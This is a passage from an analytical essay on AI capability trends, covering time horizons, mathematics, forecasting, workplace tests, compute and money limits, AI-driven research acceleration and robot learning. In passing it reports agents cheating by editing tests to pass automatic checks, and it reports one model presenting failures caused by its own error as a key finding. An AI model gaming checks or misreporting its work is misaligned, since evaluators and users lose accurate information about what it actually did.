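If every human time is too short by half, so is every model's horizon, and correcting the error moves the line on the chart up without making it steeper. At the November rate, such an error changes the date of any milestone by only 3.6 months. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best experts, whose times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. True growth would then be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

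Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found a different problem. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably came from how little difficulty increases in this range. This can't explain the growth since then, because the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line for longer tasks.

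Extending the line far is also risky. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to the January data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. The same data can therefore be used to argue that growth will speed up or that it will level off.

A newer difficulty is that an agent may cheat by passing a task's automatic check without doing the work, for example by editing the test. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. In June 2026 METR found that it couldn't measure one model's time horizon because the model cheated so much. Counting those runs as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but counting them as failures might understate what it could do without cheating.

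### Mathematics

AI has clearly passed the best humans at one kind of mathematical work, proving statements that people have already formulated. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

The month before, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures in the field. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof and a version that a computer can check.

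OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture, from theoretical computer science, implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard for any computer. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is evidence against the idea that AI only recombines published methods.

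A count of solved problems is more informative than a few famous results, which could be luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

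AI still fails at most of the problems people give it. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. No mathematician could come close to that number in a lifetime. But a 9% success rate is useful only because mathematicians can discard the failures, which isn't possible in much of the work people do.

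### Forecasting

Forecasting takes more judgement than proving a theorem does. A forecaster has to decide which news matters and how much to trust it, and estimate how often similar events have happened. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

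In a more careful comparison, Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was too small a lead to be statistically significant. The lead was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year earlier. AI has therefore roughly matched the best forecasters without clearly passing them, and nothing about the contest suggests that it will stop improving at this level.

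### Judgement inside research organisations

AI did much worse on METR's new judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year ago it rated every model "clearly below". METR has only a few such tasks, though, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, said that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

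The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded each result by hand against a list of things it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%.

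Despite the score of 65%, Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for changes. The missing part was often the most important. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, though its own mistake had caused them. A junior researcher might make the same error, but a good supervisor would catch it before publication.

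Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

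Epoch's test probably understates progress a little, because the group removes tasks that AI has mastered. Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task and now partly automates it. But the test covers a narrow sample of professional work because it draws on one small organisation, and the 17-point gain between two versions of Fable would be more convincing if it also appeared at other organisations.

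OpenAI's own researchers also see mixed results. In September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, describes where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeed on 79% of checks on training runs. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

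If agents succeed on about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is roughly a tenth of the working week suggested by METR's chart. The gap is larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. Naam concludes that the best-known charts badly mislead people about both current AI and its future growth.

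Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can do at a real company. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are less reliable than they look because, as METR (2026) pointed out in January, its 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. The top and bottom of the fitted curve can't change shape independently, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can appear to have a shorter 80% horizon.

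Real tasks can also be impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that has no fix, or to find a file that someone has deleted. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the example curve from earlier, that cuts the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about five. A small share of impossible requests could explain a fivefold difference without the agent being any less able. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis, along with the possibility that Anthropic is further ahead than the two companies that published data. Epoch's November scores give some support to the second objection.

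### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025) is probably the best evidence that AI is improving quickly outside mathematics and coding. It gives agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When it was released in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

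With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, so the improvement is clearly large. But a pass mark can exaggerate it. If agents' work had been just below the standard on many projects, a modest gain in quality would have been enough for those projects to pass. The early score may also have understated what agents could do, since agents that passed on only six projects may have done useful parts of many others.

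The score covers only projects that a client could describe in writing and a stranger could complete on a computer, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelancers' work, let alone 41% of all jobs. The projects leave out the work of finding out what the client wants, and all the jobs that depend on knowing an organisation for years. A client also can't tell in advance which results will be good. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, and having an AI attempt the project and someone check it costs $80. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails, trying the AI first saves money once it succeeds more than about 13% of the time. At a 41.3% success rate, the average cost falls to about $430, but the client still hires a freelancer for most projects.

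It would help to know how often a second freelancer matches the first. If equally good professionals passed only 70% of the time because judges and clients have different tastes, a 41% pass rate would be much closer to human performance than it sounds, but if they nearly always passed, most of the gap would remain.

### Does it come down to checking?

The usual explanation for this unevenness is that AI improves fastest on verifiable tasks, because developers can score millions of attempts automatically during training. A research plan that may take two years to produce results is much harder to score this way.

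Checking also helps after training. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, then 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer, which a proof checker can identify. Without a reliable checker, the user has no easy way to choose among the 20 answers. A model that fails nine times out of ten can therefore still be the best mathematician in the world, although the same success rate would be unacceptable for an office manager making decisions.

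Much of the evidence fits the idea that AI does best when its results can be checked. AI is strongest in mathematics and weaker on Epoch's tasks, especially the open-ended ones. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Forecasting also fits, though less obviously. Nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made, but they can check it later, and developers can train and test their systems on thousands of past questions. So the need for judgement doesn't seem to be the obstacle in itself, as long as somebody can later score the result.

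OpenAI's figures fit less well with the idea that agents do better when their work is easy to check. Engineers can test whether a change to the software that runs a model makes it faster without altering its answers, yet agents fail three-quarters of the complex tasks of this kind. They do far better at checking training runs, which seems to require more judgement about what looks wrong. One possible reason is that the coding tasks require extensive knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, whereas METR's tasks are deliberately self-contained. Lack of context may therefore explain part of the gap that people attribute to lack of checking. It would probably be easier to fix, because a company can give an agent its documents and past discussions.

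Part of the gap comes from how people measure success. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole, which suggests that automatic tests missed things that matter to people. A program can pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that no one wants to maintain it. In such cases, AI is worse at the verifiable task than its score implies, because the tests checked only part of it.

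The explanation is weakest when applied to the speed of progress. People judge the results in the Remote Labor Index, and many kinds of freelance work can't be checked automatically, but scores there have risen very fast. We can crudely compare this progress with progress in mathematics by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because percentages have little room to rise near 100%. By Todd's figures for FrontierMath, AI's odds of success doubled about every two months between the end of 2025 and September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, they doubled about every 2.6 months. The tests are too different for a precise comparison, but AI seems to be improving at open-ended work too. It is further behind there than in mathematics, and may be catching up only slightly more slowly.

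So checking explains a good deal about where AI is strong today, but gives little reason to think that the other areas will stay weak. Progress in those areas may depend on whether AI can do the checking. If a model could reliably recognise a better research plan, developers could use it to score millions of plans. Epoch found that models preferred their own work to better human work, which is a bad sign because a judge with that bias would reward the mistakes it already makes. METR's test on philosophical arguments is another bad sign. Developers can try to improve models' judgement in both areas, but neither result shows how hard that will be.

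An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents pairs of tasks that take people equally long and need equal knowledge of the organisation, with an automatic check available for only one task in each pair. If agents did about equally well on both, context or length would matter more than checking. Researchers would also have to grade both tasks by hand, in case the automatic check passed flawed work and created a false difference.

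### What would count against superhuman ability spreading

Suppose METR, Epoch and several ordinary employers agreed on a fixed set of open-ended tasks, such as designing a study, planning a product or reorganising a struggling team. Each year, the best AI systems and experienced professionals would do the same tasks with the same information, and experts would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. The organisers would keep tasks that AI had mastered, so that scores stayed comparable across years. For decisions that take a long time to play out, they would also check the outcomes later.

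The expectation that superhuman ability will spread would be in serious doubt if, by the end of 2029, AI's horizon on checkable tasks had grown at least another hundredfold but experts still usually preferred the professionals' work. A hundredfold increase takes about two years at the latest doubling time, so the 2029 date allows for some slowdown. The expectation would also be weakened, though less dramatically, if AI reached the level of a good professional on the tasks experts judge and then stayed there for years while it kept improving at mathematics. That would suggest that human judgement can teach a machine to be as good as people but not much better.

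## Whether AI progress can keep its pace

Forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years assume that something like the recent growth will continue. AI's time horizons have doubled every few months since 2024, but past growth is a poor guide to whether they will keep growing or soon level off.

### Two curves that start alike

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. An S-curve starts in nearly the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling, as the growth of bacteria does when they use up the food in a dish. The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit with one that starts at 1 and follows an S-curve. The second quantity equals 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) after t years, so it nearly doubles each year at first but always stays below 1,000.

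| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two curves differ by only 3%, and measurements of AI are far too imprecise for anyone to detect that gap. After ten years the gap is obvious, but by then the S-curve has less than one doubling left.

Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks that as each technology levels off, a new one takes over and climbs more steeply, so that "a cascade of S-curves" adds up to lasting exponential growth. His model for this is the computer chip. Theodore Modis thinks growth as a whole will level off too.

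Modis forecast that internet use would level off at about 72% of people, but use in the United States later passed 90%. He was right that growth would level off, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, but it was hard to predict where. AI has no such obvious maximum, so the limit of its progress is even harder to estimate by fitting an S-curve.

Kurzweil's cascade has a different weakness because it depends on the next technology arriving in time and being worth paying for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives passenger aircraft as an example of progress that stalled. Their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Concorde flew more than twice as fast from 1976, but it was so expensive to run that airlines retired it in 2003. By contrast, new methods made DNA sequencing improve faster than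 exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

AI developers made one such switch in 2024, when they began to rely much more on training models to reason. Over the previous decade, most progress had come from making models larger. Whether developers can keep up the pace of progress depends partly on the resources they can put into it.

### Compute, chips and electricity

Compute has been the main driver of AI progress so far. The compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Developers keep buying more because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. These are patterns in past data and may not hold for much larger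 models.

Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that compute can keep growing at this rate until 2030, when the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. They expect electricity to become a limit around then. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They think the United States is building enough power stations and connections to support a run of about 10 gigawatts. For comparison, OpenAI has planned a data centre of 1.2 gigawatts and Meta one of more than 2.

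This growth couldn't continue for long after 2030. The power developers use to train frontier models has grown 2.3-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate from 10 gigawatts in 2030, one training run would need 280 gigawatts in 2034, more than half of average US electricity use. More efficient chips could delay the problem, but the trend already includes years of efficiency improvements.

Chip production can't expand quickly either, because a new factory takes three to five years to build. A developer can get around this for a while by buying a larger share of existing chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. A company that went from owning 10% to owning all of them would have only ten times as much compute, which is about 20 months of growth at the present rate.

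Nvidia's sales are a rough measure of how fast the supply of compute is growing. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's November report *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year while its cost has grown 2.8-fold, so each dollar has bought roughly 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. If that still holds, doubled sales mean about 2.9 times as much new compute. To sustain fourfold growth, developers would have to make up the difference with other companies' chips, longer training runs or a larger share of chips for training.

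### Data and algorithms

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet contains about ten trillion tokens of high-quality text. The largest training sets are already close to that size. Video could supply at least a hundred times as many tokens, enough for nearly five years if training sets keep growing at their recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, so video may be a poor replacement for text.

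Developers can also have models write their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers. In fields without such a check, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next and make the models worse, which researchers call model collapse. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow AI first in open-ended work, where it is already weaker.

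Bengio and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, but they say the evidence can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. After five years, training would be 32 times as efficient at the low end of that range and almost 7,800 times as efficient at the high end.

One warning of a slowdown has been partly tested. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in the compute used for reasoning training to slow by 2026, because it would be approaching all the training compute that companies had. Whether or not that growth slowed, METR found in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Developers may have found other ways to improve their models, perhaps with AI's help.

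### Money

If a frontier training run cost $300 million in 2025 and the cost kept rising 2.8-fold a year, one run would cost about $52 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2033. Investors will fund such runs only if they expect to earn the money back.

So far, revenue growth has given them good reason to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

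The same accounts contain some warning signs. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. It also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion sounds far worse, but most of that was an accounting charge.)

Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at $17 billion a quarter. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, cumulative revenue would pass $895 billion within two years, but at 10% a quarter it would take about four and a half years, and Anthropic has other expenses to cover from that revenue. The commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast.

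If investors lost confidence and spending on training stopped growing, a rough calculation suggests that AI progress would continue at about 59% of its former pace. The calculation uses Altman's rule that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources behind it, and counts better algorithms as extra compute. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, developers have in effect 12 times as much compute each year. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing would still give them 1.4 times as much, or about 4.3 times after counting better algorithms. The logarithm of 4.3 is about 59% of the logarithm of 12. If researchers also found new algorithms at half the usual pace because they could run fewer experiments, progress would drop to about 36% of its former pace.

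An actual fall in spending would slow progress more, though not all at once, because developers would keep the chips they had already bought. Spending could then fall further, since weaker new models would bring in less revenue to pay for the next ones. Spending could also start to fall without any technical failure. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, which Bengio and colleagues take as a sign that more scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return.

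### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could make up for slower growth in compute by doing more of the research itself. Economists often study this with a simple model, in which A is the level of AI software and S is the amount of research going into it. Software improves at the rate

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research, then the amount of research, S, rises in proportion to software quality, A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing more and more research.

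The table uses invented values and starts each case at threefold growth a year.

| λ and β | λ/β | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 32-fold again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.67 | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |

In the first case, the formula makes software infinitely good after about 4.6 years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the acceleration first. The model is useful for asking whether growth would speed up, but not for predicting how far the acceleration would go.

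People who doubt the feedback often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growing at the same rate.

That finding doesn't settle whether λ/β exceeds 1, because the ratio also depends on how much people achieved in those 13 years. If the economy's productivity grows by 1.5% a year, it rises by only about a fifth while research effort doubles, which implies a ratio of about 0.3. But Bloom and colleagues also found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. That increase in effort sustained a roughly millionfold rise in the number of transistors over forty years, which implies a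 ratio of nearly 5. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but AI research would slow down with the first ratio and speed up dramatically with the second. Which way it goes depends on which case AI software resembles more, and Bengio and colleagues say there is very little evidence about such feedback.

Limited compute makes acceleration harder, because researchers have to test their ideas and AI that writes code faster doesn't by itself provide more chips. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, doubling the labour raises S by only about 41%, and growth speeds up only if λ/β exceeds 2. Large experiments also take time. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

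### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

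Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

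That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's acceleration would look larger than it was. Progress forecast to take five years at the old pace would take 2.6 years at 1.9 times that pace, but 3.6 years at 1.4 times.

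METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, so if the pace has doubled, AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current progress. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, had suggested that the company might have trained it with more compute than the trend would predict, in which case the jump in ability could be temporary. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because METR saw the compute data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped only once, but that the newer internal models make this hard to believe.

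Anthropic's staff feel a much larger effect. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a twofold acceleration in AI progress is compatible with a tenfold gain for researchers. Growth in training compute drives part of that progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers must then be working about four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times.

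This shouldn't count as strong confirmation of the polls, because Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The argument also implies that if ideas are getting harder to find faster than before, AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at the new pace.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for whether AI can keep its pace, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts of future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason, but it leaves the public relying largely on METR's judgement, and Bot Mutiny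 notes that METR itself admits criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", whereas in the private version it considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

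It is likely that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason, but the evidence on how long this can last is much weaker. One year of faster progress is too short a period to tell whether λ/β exceeds 1, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop by 2030 and consider all of them plausible. The historical parallels in the table come from Bengio and colleagues.

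| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law |
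| Progress accelerates | Mental work at or above human level | DNA sequencing |

In the first scenario, today's methods reach basic limits, investment drops, or nobody finds the next big idea. In the second, developers can still make models larger, but training in reasoning carries over to other kinds of work less well than they hoped. The fourth depends on new algorithms and on AI increasingly helping with its own development.

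The scenarios are a useful reminder that a stall and superhuman AI are both possible, but they don't come with probabilities. A stall could count as "plausible" with a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each. The experts the OECD consulted said they had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

The paper also uses evidence only up to October 2025, and some of it is out of date. The best models' time horizon of about a working week is already well beyond the stalled scenario's level for 2030. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than that scenario describes. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in the middle of 2027, about three years earlier than the third scenario requires. But AI agents are still closer to the first two scenarios on real work inside companies.

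Moore's law lasted for five decades only because companies kept hiring more researchers, so it doesn't suggest that progress stays steady without growing effort. AI progress could also keep its pace if more spending or AI itself provides the extra effort.

### How a slowdown would show up

A slowdown will be hard to recognise at first. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that AI's capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, even if the models keep improving, and METR notes that this is happening with Anthropic's benchmarks. Flattening scores are evidence of a slowdown only if the test still has plenty of tasks that the best models fail.

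One disappointing model wouldn't show that progress had slowed. After a year, time horizons growing at the latest rate would be only three times as long as those doubling every seven months, the older rate, and some single measurements are more uncertain than that. Distinguishing the two rates would take about a year of models from several developers.

Spending would probably show a slowdown earlier, because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they train the models. Several quarters of falling data-centre revenue at Nvidia, with no rise at its competitors, would suggest slower growth in compute a year or two later. Developers could also publish how much each tenfold increase in compute improves results on a fixed set of hard tasks. If the gain kept shrinking, today's methods would be nearing their limits, even if spending continued.

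METR could test whether AI is speeding up AI research by repeating its assessment every six months and dating each model from when Anthropic's staff first used it. If AI did a growing share of the research but the company's progress slowed to its pace before October 2025, then new ideas becoming harder to find or a shortage of compute for experiments would be cancelling out AI's help. If developers kept quadrupling their compute until the end of 2028 and the best models' time horizon still took more than a year to double, there would be serious doubt that AI progress can keep its pace.

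## AI in robots and vehicles

Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily bring us closer to a robot plumber. Physical work needs hands, sensors and batteries as well as intelligence, and nobody will hire an intelligent robot that does the job badly. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over physical jobs too, so their forecast depends on robots, unlike forecasts about mathematics or software.

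### Levels of physical ability

The easiest level is to do one task in a controlled place. A welding arm in a car factory can do this because a conveyor brings each car to the same spot and a fence keeps people away. The next level is to do many tasks in one place. In a hospital, for example, a robot could fetch linen, open doors and restock cupboards along corridors already on its map.

Doing any ordinary task in an unfamiliar place, as plumbers do every working day, is much harder. The highest level is to do all this safely and at a cost competitive with that of human workers.

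The cost of using a robot depends on its price, how much human help it needs, and how fast it works. Suppose a cleaning robot costs $10 an hour to own and run, and a remote worker paid $30 an hour has to help it a fifth of the time. Each hour then costs $16, compared with $25 for a human cleaner. But if the robot works at half the cleaner's speed, it costs $32 to do what the cleaner does in an hour.

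Machines won't necessarily reach these levels in order. A driverless taxi does only one task, but it does it on thousands of streets among unpredictable people, so in some ways it is more advanced than a robot that does fifty tasks in one laboratory.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a small child. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving feel easy to us because evolution refined them over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had only a short time to evolve.

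The paradox is partly out of date, since computers now recognise faces very well and some robots can run, but the general pattern still holds. In the same year that AI was producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, robotics researchers were still reporting how often a robot could clear a table.

The evolutionary explanation doesn't predict how long the gap will last, because a skill that took evolution a long time to produce might not take engineers long to copy. A shortage of training data may be a better explanation, and it depends on how robots learn.

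### How a robot turns pictures into movements

Most current research uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one that Google DeepMind made by further training its Gemini model to predict robot actions.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. The robot's cameras photograph the room, and software turns the pictures, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints into numbers that a neural network can process together. Developers have trained the network on text and images, so it can connect the word "cup" with the right part of the picture. The network then produces a short sequence of movements, for example as target positions for each joint over the next second. The motors carry out some or all of the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle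 repeats until the cup is in the sink.

Large networks are often too slow to control a robot's hand directly. Google DeepMind therefore runs the main network in a data centre and a smaller one on the robot that turns the main network's output into movements. If the main network produces an output four times a second and the motors need 50 commands a second, each output has to cover about 13 commands.

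### Where the training data comes from

To train such a model, developers need recordings that pair camera footage with movements that worked. The most direct way to get them is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task and the model learns to imitate the recording. This produces exactly the data developers need, but each hour of it takes at least an hour of someone's time. A robot trained only on good demonstrations may also fail to recover from its first mistake, because the demonstrations contain no mistakes.

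Online video is far more plentiful than data recorded on robots and shows people doing almost everything, but it doesn't record how much force they use. Simulation lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once without breaking anything. It has worked well for walking, but simulators are much worse at imitating cloth, liquids and friction, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot.

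Robots can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, as long as a person or a program can judge the result. Someone usually has to put everything back after each attempt, and some attempts break the robot or the objects it handles. Scientific American reports that most humanoid robots are still learning with teleoperators or in simulators.

A rough calculation shows how little of this data there is. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 560 million hours to read the roughly ten trillion tokens of good text on the public internet. A thousand robots that each recorded eight hours of work a day, 250 days a year, would collect 2 million hours a year and need about 280 years to match that. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of cleaning, though. Children learn to use their hands in a few years, so a better learning method might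 need far less data. Robots in use can also record their work, so the shortage could ease quickly once companies sell many of them.

### Tests in unfamiliar settings

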